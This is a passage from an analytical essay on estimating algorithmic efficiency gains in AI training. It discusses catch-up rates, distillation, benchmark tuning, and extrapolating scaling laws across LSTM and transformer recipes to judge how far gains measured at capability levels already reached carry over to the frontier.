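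The gap between the two scores is an observation, measured in points. To convert it into a compute factor, Ho needed to know how much compute GPT-3's recipe would take to match gpt-oss-20b, and nobody has done that training run. Ho instead estimated it from the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models, and got a gain of 2× to 5× a year. Over five years, those rates compound to about 32× and 3,100×, and a single pair of scores at equal compute is compatible with both totals.

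The conversion is loose because it depends on how steeply the old recipe's score rises with compute. In the invented example, the new recipe scores 57 and the old one 50 with the same 10^25 FLOP. If the old recipe gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, it would need about 5 times as much compute to close the gap. If it gains 5 points, it would need about 25 times as much, and if it gains 20 points, only about 2.2 times. It is easier to get a compute factor from the same two recipes by training the new one with less compute until its score falls to 50. But that factor is G(50), the gain at the old recipe's level, which equals G(57) only if the two curves are parallel.

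Comparisons at equal compute can reach the frontier only when a lab sets a new record without using more compute than it did for its last one. This may have happened recently, since Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. More commonly, compute grows too, and few models are close enough in compute to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried this direct comparison, starting with models that were at the frontier when they were released, but the restriction left it with too little data. Even a clean comparison gives the result in points on some test, not as a compute factor.

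### Extending the old recipe's curve

Another reply is that analysts do not need to see the old recipe reach a level if they know the shape of its curve. Hernandez and Brown themselves suggested fitting a scaling law to affordable runs and extrapolating it to levels where a direct test would be too expensive.

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Epoch AI asked how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The wording is almost the same as that of the counterfactual definition. Epoch fitted a curve to the scores of earlier GPT models and estimated about 9× on GPQA Diamond, the science exam. It also warned that a very large answer could be a "purely fictional hypothetical". There is not enough text to pre-train a model with many orders of magnitude more compute than Grok 4 used, and making up the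 shortage with model-generated text would probably change the scaling behaviour. A fitted curve can therefore extend to compute levels where the training recipe it describes no longer works.

The formula does not indicate where this happens. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that their equation gives an accuracy even for a network that trains on far more images than it performs operations, which is impossible because processing an image takes at least one operation.

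Extrapolation gives analysts an estimate of F_old(P), which is much better than having none, and for a modest answer such as 9× the estimate may well be close. But it is still a prediction about a training run, and the only way to check it is to train the old recipe at that scale.

### Training the old recipe later

Researchers have sometimes trained older algorithms alongside newer ones. Gundlach and colleagues did this with modern transformers and LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers replaced in language modelling. By Ho's account of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. These are real measurements of G because both sides of the ratio come from training runs. But every LSTM run used less than 10^17 FLOP, and Grok 4's run was at least five billion times larger. After speaking to Hans Gundlach, Ho had the impression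 that the team did not have the compute to go further.

Rearranging the definition gives F_old(P) = G(P) × F_new(P), so the comparison run needs G(P) times as much compute as the frontier run, and G(P) is the factor the experiment is meant to measure. The larger the improvement, the less likely it is that anyone has enough compute to measure it. If a new recipe reaches the frontier with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and is five times as efficient as its predecessor, the predecessor needs 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, five times the largest known training run. If the new recipe is a thousand times as efficient, the predecessor needs 5 × 10^29 FLOP.

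A lab could make the comparison later, once it had enough compute. If frontier training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, that would take about one year after the new recipe appears for a fivefold gain, two years for a 25-fold gain, and a little over four years for a thousandfold gain. The lab would then have to use as much compute as the world's largest training run on a recipe it already knew was obsolete, and the result would describe a capability level that the frontier had already passed.

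Most researchers cannot run even tests on a smaller budget than that. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill call for experiments to replace statistical arguments about past models, but they concede that testing an innovation at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run. Only a handful of companies have that much, and they have commercial reasons to use it on their next model.

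Cost therefore keeps the gain at the newest level unobserved. A lab with enough money and interest could train last year's recipe at enormous scale as soon as it released its new model, and it would learn G at the current frontier. Above the frontier, no budget makes the measurement possible, because the first run to reach a higher level makes that level the new frontier.

A forecaster can try to build a model that does without the missing number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* splits progress into efficiency, the amount of research that AI systems produce per unit of compute on tasks they can already do, and capability, the share of research tasks they can do at all. The paper takes its rate of efficiency progress from studies of fixed tasks, where efficiency can be measured, and tracks capability separately through the length of the tasks that models can complete.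 This is a cleaner use of the evidence than multiplying a catch-up rate into a forecast of what future models will be able to do, but it does not remove the difficulty altogether. The paper's equations apply a single efficiency figure to every task that AI can perform, including those it has only just learned, so the forecast still assumes that efficiency on newly automated tasks improves at the rate that researchers measured on old ones.

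## Whether gains at reached levels overstate or understate gains at the frontier

Forecasters who lack a rate of efficiency gains for the frontier usually substitute the rate from capability levels already reached. If they knew whether that rate was too low or too high, they could at least use it as a lower or upper bound, but researchers have made serious arguments for both possibilities.

### What the first success leaves out

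Hernandez and Brown left AlexNet's own contribution out of their 44-fold gain, and they believed that such omissions hide most of the progress. OpenAI's summary of their work compares AI progress to the "tick-tock" cycle in chipmaking. A new capability first takes a great deal of compute to reach (the tick), and more efficient versions follow (the tock). An efficiency series records only the tocks, although the breakthrough behind the tick may already have reduced the compute required from "totally infeasible" to "merely high".

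Hernandez and Brown's example was the board game Go. DQN, a system from 2013, learned to play video games by trial and error. AlphaGo, from 2016, played Go at the level of the best professionals. They thought a scaled-up DQN could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, or more, to play as well, but nobody tried it. They could measure a later gain in Go, when AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, a year later with an eighth of the compute.

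Hernandez and Brown then used the most extreme baseline, brute-force search. For example, a program that sorts 20 items by trying every possible order may have to go through about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, while a good sorting method needs fewer than 100 comparisons. For 40 items, the number of orders is about 8 × 10^47. Any later refinement of the sorting method is negligible compared with the gain over brute force. They took this as some support for the claim that efficiency at a task often improves faster before anyone has managed the task than afterwards.

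Hernandez and Brown (2020) guessed that new capabilities might represent an efficiency gain of 100× or more. If a 100× gain comes on top of the 25× they measured for image recognition between 2012 and 2018, the total is 2,500×. The yearly gain then rises from 1.7× to 3.7×, and their estimate of the increase in effective compute rises from 7.5-million-fold to 750-million-fold.

The argument is stronger for total gains than for yearly rates. The gain over brute force grows with the length of the list, so it has no definite size. It also accumulated over the whole history of the field, so we can infer little from it about how much recipes improved last year. In the Go example, a gain of 1,000× over the three years from DQN to AlphaGo is 10× a year, close to the 8× that Hernandez and Brown measured for the single year from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero. On those numbers, the measured series misses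 most of the total gain but still gives about the right yearly rate. Both figures are weak, since the 1,000× is a guess and the 8× comes from one research group.

Tuning adds a smaller bias in the same direction. Only AlexNet's developers were aiming for AlexNet's accuracy, and retuning the later networks for it could only raise the measured gain.

### A level that the old recipe cannot reach

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, described a harder case while discussing how an intelligence explosion might unfold, in which a paradigm shift brings massive progress without much growth in effective compute. This puzzled a reader, because effective compute is by definition the compute that the old paradigm would need for the same performance. The reader suggested that this amount might be infinite, meaning that no amount of compute would let the old paradigm catch up.

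Davidson answered that the figure depends on which paradigm is used to measure it. If each doubling of compute in a new paradigm added as much capability as a 1,000-fold increase does today, AI might make more than ten years' worth of progress at the 2020 to 2025 pace. Measured in the old paradigm, this would count as over ten orders of magnitude of effective compute, while researchers working in the new paradigm might see algorithms improve by only a couple of orders of magnitude.

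A 100-fold efficiency gain within the new paradigm is worth 6.6 doublings of compute. Each doubling is equivalent to a 1,000-fold increase in compute under the old paradigm, so the whole gain is equivalent to a 10^20-fold increase. A catch-up study comparing early and late models of the new kind would measure a gain of 100×. A forecaster who multiplied today's effective compute by that figure would underestimate the gain by 18 orders of magnitude.

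Reasoning models are the closest real example of a paradigm shift. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, OpenAI's step from GPT-4o to o1 raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a science exam, from 48% to 77%, and on the hardest problems of MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, from 50% to 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and the same amount of further pre-training would have changed the scores very little. (OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and o1 also uses more compute for each answer.) Epoch extrapolated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9× more pre-training compute to match o1 on the science exam, which is a large gain for one change of method. By the paradigm-shift argument, the catch-up rate could understate frontier progress by any factor, but the one recent shift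 that researchers have tried to convert into compute gives no sign of an extreme factor.

### Copying a stronger model

Developers behind the frontier can learn from a better model, which the developer of the best model cannot do. Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho argued that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach old capability levels without raising the frontier. Ho adds that analysts usually count only the small model's training run. This omits the larger model's compute, and the difference appears as an efficiency gain.

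The standard illustration is DistilBERT. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, trained a "student" model with 66 million parameters to imitate BERT, a "teacher" with 110 million. The student scored 77.0 on a collection of nine language-understanding tests, 97% of BERT's 79.5. According to Ho, the student needed only 3% of BERT's training compute, a gain of thirty to forty times.

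That 3% seems to use the wrong baseline. Sanh and colleagues report about 90 hours of training on 8 graphics processors, or 720 processor-hours. They compare this with one day on 1,024 processors, or 24,576 processor-hours, which gives 2.9%. But the second figure is for RoBERTa, a later model with BERT's design, and they give none for BERT itself, so the gain over BERT may have been much smaller. They also built the student from every second layer of its teacher, the trained BERT. When they started from random numbers instead, the student scored 3.7 points lower.

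How the teacher's compute is counted matters more than the exact percentage. Suppose that training a teacher takes 100 units of compute, training a student from it takes 3, and reaching the student's level without a teacher would also take 100. Counting only the student's training gives a 33-fold gain. Counting both runs gives 103 units, so there is no gain. If the developer trains ten students from the same teacher, each accounts for 13 units, including a tenth of the teacher's compute, and the gain is nearly eightfold.

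*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) tested this trade-off by training teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beat ordinary training only up to a certain amount of student compute, which grew with the student's size, and was worthwhile only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. With enough compute and data, ordinary training did at least as well. Some students outperformed their teachers, so Ho's rule is not strict. A lab could conceivably use its best model to train a slightly better one, although these experiments were far too small to show whether that works at the frontier.

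Synthetic data, text that one model writes for another to train on, raises the same problem. Developers of phi-4 used GPT-4o to write much of its training material, and this writing took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. The budget does not include the compute used to train GPT-4o.

Distillation can lower the cost of a fixed score year after year, for as long as the frontier keeps rising. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) objected that once every lab distils its models, the small ones improve only as fast as the large ones. Byrnes replied that this is enough to keep costs falling. For example, one developer distils a strong model into a student with 100 billion parameters, and a year later another distils a stronger model into a student with 40 billion that scores the same. The frontier can rise through extra compute alone, so catch-up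 can look fast in a year when nobody has improved a recipe.

How much of the measured gain comes from copying is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and for smaller Qwen models that its developers trained to imitate it:

| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH | GPQA Diamond | AIME (school olympiad problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
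| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% | 79.8% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% | 28.9% |

The 7-billion-parameter student keeps 95% of its teacher's score on MATH and 69% on the GPQA science exam. An analyst who sets the threshold at 90% on MATH would credit it with a huge gain, while one who sets it at 60% on GPQA would not count it at all. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation cuts compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, which is less than the tenfold gap in compute between the leading labs and their poorer rivals.

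Researchers can also exclude distilled models, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does in its main estimate, adding them back as a check. Aaron Scher of MIRI noted that the results were similar either way, which is evidence against a large bias. But developers often do not disclose whether they distilled a model, so researchers cannot reliably tell which models to exclude. Even frontier models may be distilled. Ho sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, in which case o3's training compute is understated too.

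### Knowing the goal and the test

A follower also knows that the goal can be reached, an advantage Ho compares to the four-minute mile. For example, after Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold within seven months from little more than a general description of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and by Ho's estimate used about half the compute. Ho guessed that AlphaFold 2 was still the more efficient of the two. Knowing that AlphaFold 2 worked therefore spared the academics a long search but did not give them a more efficient method. This knowledge shortens the time between one success and the next, which raises any yearly rate computed from release dates. Analysts cannot remove the effect because they cannot observe how long the second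 success would have taken without the first.

Developers catching up to a level also know the test that measures it and can tune their models to it. Scher pointed out that the index behind the MIRI estimates includes tasks that require a model to use software tools over many steps. Almost nobody trained models for such tasks two years earlier, so the older models score badly and the fall in compute looks larger than it would on the older tests. Such tuning exaggerates both catch-up and frontier progress.

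One way to reduce these effects is to fix the data and model size. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model of at most 124 million parameters to a fixed prediction error in the shortest time. Every entrant uses the same data, and the organisers publish each record in full. Gundlach estimated that efficiency had improved about 1.6× a year since GPT-2 in 2019. A rough allowance for better data and better use of data raised the estimate to 2.2×.

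A real efficiency gain at a capability level already reached may not carry over to the frontier. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, does not expect some of the winning tricks to work in larger models, and the gains were slightly greater for the small model than for larger ones.

### Whether successive gains multiply

Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commenter on AI forecasting, objects to multiplying the yearly rates. Suppose a farm grows equal amounts of apples, oranges and pears, then increases its apple harvest tenfold in 2022, its orange harvest tenfold in 2023, and its pear harvest tenfold in 2024. Its total harvest has grown tenfold, not 1,000-fold. Nesov argues that most algorithmic gains are like this. A better method of filtering training text may stop helping when larger models need more text than the filter lets through, and data that teaches weak models to pass one year's benchmarks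 helps little with the next year's.

Suppose that recipe B is five times as efficient as recipe A at a score of 50, and a year later recipe C is five times as efficient as B at a score of 70. Multiplying the two gains gives 25× for C over A. But if B's advantage came from a small collection of excellent text that runs out before a model can reach 70, then B needs as much compute as A at that level, and C's gain over A is only 5×. Researchers can measure this gain directly below the frontier by training A and C to the same score.

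Nesov prefers comparisons that test all the methods on one dataset. In one of these, which left out mixture-of-experts designs, a modernised transformer was about five times as efficient as the original from six years before. That is 1.3× a year, far below the usual figure of 3× to 4×. Another participant in the discussion replied that most improvements survive at larger scales, as the transformer's advantage over LSTMs has, and pointed to cases where gains compounded for at least three years. The reply shows that some gains last, but Nesov is right that many others don't. A rate that includes both kinds overstates progress more over a long forecast than over a single year.

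Byrnes divides what people call algorithmic progress into five kinds. He has never trained a language model, and his estimates of their sizes are rough guesses. The last column of the table follows from how analysts measure this progress.

| Kind of progress | Byrnes's guess at its size | Effect on a gain measured at an old level |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Large for the transformer, then less than 10× in all since 2018 | Counted, at the size it has at that level |
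| Methods that make long inputs practical | Important, no figure | Mostly missing if the old level needs only short inputs |
| Better use of particular hardware | Perhaps 20× over a crude first attempt, with a ceiling | Missing from counts of operations, included in costs |
| Data, including distillation | Important, no figure | Counted, with no split between help for everyone and help for followers |
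| New kinds of training and use, such as reasoning and image input | Not a matter of efficiency | Counted only where it helps at the old level |

A commenter disputed the last row, arguing that reasoning is an efficiency gain like any other because a small model with reasoning can match a much larger one without it. That is true at levels both models reach.

Byrnes applied the scheme to nanochat, a small model that costs about $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes split the 600-fold saving into 6× for cheaper hardware, 5× for better learning algorithms, 2.5× for better use of hardware and 8× for better data. Software accounts for 100×, or 1.9× a year. If Nesov is right and the data gain does not carry over to larger models, the software gain that applies at the frontier is 12.5×, or 1.4× a year.

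When a method's gains grow with scale, its advantage at a level already reached may understate its advantage at the frontier.

### The spread of capabilities and the growth of the best

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the two readings of a shifted curve the access effect (more developers can reach a given level) and the performance effect (each developer can reach a higher level with the same budget). Distillation and tuning to a test can widen access without improving what the leading developers can do. Whether the measured rate is too high or too low therefore depends on which effect an analyst cares about.

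In an invented example, the compute needed for a certain score falls 30-fold in a year, with better recipes accounting for 3×, a stronger teacher for 5× and tuning to the benchmark for 2×. For a regulator who wants to know how soon others will be able to reproduce a dangerous capability, the right figure is 15×, which includes the teacher's help but leaves out the benchmark tuning. The measured gain is twice that. Scher argues for keeping distilled models in the catch-up rate on these grounds, since followers will by default use whatever models exist. If the leading labs kept their best models to themselves, as Ho thinks they could, the argument would fail and the right figure would be 3×. The difference matters for rules that track training runs by their compute. *The Closing Window* warns that such rules would become unworkable if a single consumer graphics processor were enough to train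 a dangerous model.

A forecaster of the best models should also leave out the gains from the teacher and the tuning, which reduces the 30× to 3×, and then multiply by the gain from the year's newest recipe at levels no earlier recipe had reached. If that gain was 9×, as Epoch estimated for o1, the total is at most 27× and the measured 30× is slightly too high. If it was 100×, Hernandez and Brown's guess for new capabilities, the measured rate is ten times too low.

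The best statistical comparison suggests that gains are smaller at the frontier than at reached levels. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compute explained 77% of the top model's score on MMLU-Pro in the earliest period and 88% in the latest, and the growth in compute was enough to account for the whole improvement. Among the smallest models that could score 15%, better recipes explained a growing share. But a small share can still be a large gain, since frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold (3.7 orders of magnitude), and the 7.5× efficiency gain that developers shared (0.9 orders of magnitude) is still roughly 3× a year. The data end in March 2025, before the year in which, by Ho's account, models improved without much growth in training compute.

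Experiments can reduce some of these errors. A developer can train a small model with and without a teacher model, or score it on tests that nobody has trained for. But experiments cannot measure how much a new training recipe contributes at a capability level the old recipe has never reached, and whether forecasts for the best models are too high or too low depends on that contribution.

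## Extrapolating scaling laws to levels the old recipe never reached

To estimate F_old(P), researchers train a series of small models with the old recipe, each with several times the compute of the one before. They fit a scaling law to the results, extend the curve to the new model's performance, and read off the compute at that point.

Most work on extrapolating scaling laws measures performance by the loss, because the loss falls smoothly as compute grows. On hard benchmarks, small models score close to zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

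### When a gain is the same at every scale

Suppose that both recipes follow power laws with the same floor:

L_old = E + A × C^(−a)

L_new = E + B × C^(−b)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A and B set the height of each curve, and the exponents a and b set how steeply the loss falls. If the new recipe reaches some loss with compute C, the old recipe needs an amount F that satisfies A × F^(−a) = B × C^(−b). Solving for F and dividing by C gives the gain:

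G = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the power on C is zero and the gain is (A/B)^(1/a) at every scale, so one comparison between small models would also give the gain for the largest models. If the exponents differ, the gain is scale-dependent, meaning that it changes with the amount of training compute. It grows with compute if the new recipe has the larger exponent, and shrinks if it has the smaller one, in which case it can drop below 1. With a = 0.08 and b = 0.10, for example, the power on C is 0.25, so a recipe that is 3 times as efficient at 10^18 FLOP would be 300 times as efficient at 10^26.

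### A floor above the new model's performance

The formula for G assumes that both recipes have the same loss floor. If the old recipe's floor is higher, the compute it needs grows without limit as the target loss approaches that floor, and no finite amount is enough to reach the floor or go below it. The accuracy ceiling that Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for image recognition is the same kind of limit.

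E should not depend on the network, since it stands for the unpredictability of the text itself. But a shortage of data can act like a higher floor. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 fitted the formula that relates loss to the number of parameters N and training tokens D, with these constants:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Suppose an old recipe depends on carefully selected text, of which only 10^12 tokens exist. The last term then cannot fall below 0.18, so the loss cannot fall below 1.87 however many parameters the developer adds. A new recipe that learns as well from ordinary web text could use 10^13 tokens, which lowers the limit to 1.78. If the new recipe reaches 1.85, the old one cannot match it, however much compute it uses. Small runs of the old recipe would not reveal this limit, because they would not use up the selected text.

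### LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues used extrapolation to find out which inventions had reduced the compute needed to train language models. Ho and colleagues had estimated from historical records that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3× a year, which compounds to about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team first took a small transformer, put older components back one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes had reduced compute by less than a factor of 2. All of them together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, gave 6.28× at a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP. The team then multiplied this by 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenization, all taken from other studies. The total is about 60×, less than a three-hundredth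 of the historical estimate.

They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes on the same web text, in runs of roughly 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 11 million, and they put equal effort into tuning each. After subtracting a floor of 1.9 from every loss, they fitted a power law to the best results from 10^16 FLOP upwards. The transformer's loss fell more steeply, so its advantage had grown to 26× at a loss of 4.4, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

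Most other improvements did not behave this way. The team built a "retro" model by undoing four later changes to the transformer's internal design and training schedule, and its curve was almost parallel to the modern version's. Switching between two common optimisers, the procedures that adjust the parameters, also barely changed the slope.

They found one more scale-dependent change, by calculation instead of training. The rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 puts most extra compute into a bigger network. With ten times the compute, a developer who follows it trains a network 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla study concluded that the two should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and his co-authors assumed that the Chinchilla formula is true and worked out how much compute the older rule wastes. Their expression gives these gains from switching:

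| Training compute | Gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.2× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.7× |
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 9.4× |
| 10^26 FLOP | 130× |

The gain grows because the older rule trains large networks on too little text, so the text term in the formula shrinks too slowly. The last row is well beyond the scales the paper discusses.

### Two totals from one paper

When their effects are extrapolated to the compute of recent models, these two changes account for most of the measured progress. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gives a total gain over LSTMs of 21,400× for 2025 models and a total of 6,930× for the period from 2012 to 2023. The totals differ because the first applies at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP and the second at 1.3 × 10^22.

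| | First version, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | First version, 2 × 10^23 FLOP | Later version, 2023 compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, older compute rule | 725× | 846× | 352× |
| Switch to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | nearly 10× | 3.7× |
| Everything else | 2.6× | about 2.6× | about 2.6× |
| Total | 6,930× | 21,400× | 3,360× |
| Share due to the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 91% | 88% |

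(The shares are on a logarithmic scale, so the factors add.) Between the first two columns, compute rose about 15-fold and the total tripled, although the list of inventions stayed the same.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) turns this around and asks what the same inventions would have been worth without the growth in compute. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, the 21,400× shrinks to 155×, and the time in which efficiency doubles lengthens from about 7 months to about 13. Even that slower rate comes almost entirely from the arrival of the transformer. (The paper's own discussion puts progress at 10^18 FLOP at only 20×, which is hard to square with a measured gain of 26× at a thirtieth of that compute.)

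The choice of reference recipe matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of model, a modern mixture-of-experts transformer, with more compute every year. Efficiency improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, because the mixture-of-experts design gives the same 2× gain every year. A forecaster who extends the LSTM series is predicting how badly LSTMs would have scaled, which has little bearing on how much next year's recipe will improve on this year's.

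The 2× figure may be too simple. Forethought cites two studies of the gain from mixture-of-experts designs, one estimating 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP. Both found that the gain grows with compute, but the higher estimate is for the smaller amount of compute, so the two estimates can't lie on one rising curve. If either is right, even more of the measured progress depended on growing compute.

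### How much the answer moves

A simpler version of the calculation, using only the two measured gains, shows how fragile such totals are. Between 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP, compute grows 30-fold and the gain grows 4.1-fold, from 6.28× to 26×. Since 30^0.42 is about 4.1, the gain grows as compute to the power 0.42. Extending this trend to 10^23 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude above the first point, gives a gain of 6.28 × 10^(0.42 × 8), or roughly 14,000×.

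| Power on compute | Gain at 10^23 FLOP | Gain at 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 5,700× | 130,000× |
| 0.42 | 14,000× | 510,000× |
| 0.47 | 36,000× | 2,000,000× |

Changing the exponent by 0.05 changes the estimate 2.5-fold at 10^23 FLOP and nearly fourfold at Grok 4's scale. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the general rule that uncertainty in the exponent widens a forecast in proportion to the logarithm of its distance from the fitted runs.

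A small error in the LSTM's exponent is enough to change the power by 0.05. The transformer's loss in these experiments fell with an exponent of 0.094, so by the formula for G, a power of 0.42 implies an LSTM exponent of about 0.066. If that exponent were 0.0685, the power would be 0.37. Even for the transformer, estimates of the exponent differ by more than that. Another group that used the same tokenizer got values from 0.092 to 0.106, and the Chinchilla study got 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different data.

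The floor also matters, but only if it differs between recipes. If both recipes share a floor, it cancels out of the two-point calculation, so the spread in published estimates for similar web text, from 1.68 to 2.01, makes no difference. If the transformer's floor is 1.9 and the LSTM's is 2.0, the same two measurements imply a gain of about 46,000× at 10^23 FLOP. An LSTM curve with a floor of 2.6 also passes exactly through both points. The transformer would reach a loss of about 2.5 at that scale, so in that case no LSTM could ever match it. The team fitted a separate floor for each kind of network, using all the runs on its best curve, and each came out close to 1.9. But they allowed only values between 1.3 and 2.2, and the runs used in the fit had losses far above that range.

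The paper's own revision illustrates this. In the later version, for which the team trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters, the measured gains at the same two losses are 7.9× and 29×, both slightly higher than before. But the ratio between them is smaller, so the power falls to 0.38 and the two-point estimate at 10^23 FLOP falls from 14,000× to 9,000×. The paper's total for 2023 falls by about half, from 6,930× to 3,360×.

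### Objections to the extrapolation

The most obvious objection is that the curves have to be extrapolated so far. Even the largest runs in these experiments are five orders of magnitude below 10^23 FLOP, the level the transformer's curve has to reach. The LSTM's curve has to go further, because a gain of 14,000× at 10^23 FLOP implies an LSTM run of 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly three times the largest known training run. At the usual 20 tokens of text per parameter, that would be a network of 3.4 trillion parameters trained on 68 trillion tokens. Nobody knows whether a single LSTM layer of that size would train at all.

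In support of the extrapolation, the transformer's exponent agrees with at least one larger replication, and Kaplan and colleagues found that their power law held over eight orders of magnitude. But Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how LSTMs scale. A 2021 study of speech models also found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs, whereas two other studies, from 2017 and 2022, found that changing the architecture or optimiser had little effect on the exponent. A difference in slope between transformers and LSTMs is therefore plausible, but the estimate of its size depends almost entirely on one set of small experiments.

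Tuning is a more serious worry, since a badly tuned old recipe makes the new one look better. Gundlach's team copied the LSTM's settings from strong 2017 work, then found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, was hurting it. Turning dropout off lowered the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. With an exponent of 0.066, that improvement is equivalent to about eight times the compute, more than the whole measured gain of 6.28× at the smallest scale. The team tuned the learning rate equally for all the networks, but they acknowledge that "golden" settings might exist that would narrow the gap or change the slope, and that the field took years to find good settings for transformers.

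*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, and that scaling laws appear at small sizes only among fully tuned models. If tuning matters less as models grow, poorly tuned small runs will have disproportionately high loss. The fitted curve will then be too steep, and the old recipe will look as if it scales better than it does. Undertuning the old recipe equally at every size instead raises its whole loss curve and inflates the estimated gain everywhere. The direction of the error therefore depends on which sizes were undertuned.

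The experiments also cover only pre-training, so they leave out the reasoning methods that produced much of the progress since 2024. Gundlach and his co-authors reply that reasoning models fall outside the period they study and cost much more to run. Forethought knows of no study that measures how the gain from reasoning training changes with scale. Its author suspects that the gain grows, because developers can only reward a model's successes if it sometimes succeeds, and small models rarely do. This guess is reasonable, but it doesn't include a numerical estimate that a forecaster could use.

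The team also ran no experiments on data, because a model's loss depends on the text used to test it, which makes losses on different datasets hard to compare. They relied instead on a large study whose developers reported a 10× gain for their best dataset, though most common web datasets were within 3× of one another. In the later version, they judged the estimates for data and tokenizers too uncertain to include in the totals. Data could also undermine the method itself, since a 2022 study found that discarding the right training examples can make loss fall exponentially instead of by a power law. Some data methods get worse with scale. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering training text helps at low compute and hurts at high compute, so a small experiment would wrongly suggest that filtering helps at scale.

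### Advances that need compute and advances that do not

Earlier in 2025, Jack Sanderson, Henry Josephson and colleagues drew a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, between compute-dependent advances, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. According to Gundlach's team, Sanderson's group measured a modest gain of about 1.7× from components such as rotary position encoding (which tells the network where each token stands in the text) and estimated that moving from LSTMs to transformers was worth 20× to 50× at around 10^19 FLOP.

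That estimate is tied to a specific scale, so it can be compared with the extrapolated curve. At 10^19 FLOP, the two measured points imply about 300×, or a little over 200× without the later transformer improvements, which is at least four times Sanderson and Josephson's upper figure. Gundlach and colleagues instead compare their value at 2017 compute, which is 91× in the first version and 77× in the later one, with a 60× figure they attribute to Ho and colleagues. Ho's own summary gives a range of 3× to 46×. The estimates indicate that the transformer was a large improvement and that its advantage was greater than small experiments showed, but they differ severalfold on its size, even at a scale that a university could afford to test.

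The distinction affects how labs find new recipes. A lab that tested the transformer only at 10^15 FLOP would have found it just six or so times as good as the LSTM. Some recipes might even do worse than the old one in small tests but better in large ones, and a lab with little compute would discard them. The gains that researchers can measure with little compute may therefore not be representative of the gains that matter at the frontier. Forethought argues that this could imply either faster or slower progress when hardware is held fixed.

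### Forecasts that researchers have checked

Extrapolation has worked well for predicting larger runs of a single recipe. The best example is Delphi, a series of language models that Marin, an open model-development project, trained with the same recipe and different amounts of compute. Before training the largest, with 25 billion parameters and 10^23 FLOP, Marin published a forecast of its final loss, fitted to runs that used 300 times less compute. The model card for Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* reports that the forecast was right to within 0.2%. Will Held's post "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit" describes the method.

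*Predict before you train* (2026) did the same for models of particle collisions. It fitted a law to 136 combinations of compute and model size, each using at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and predicted the results of five larger runs that used up to 113 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

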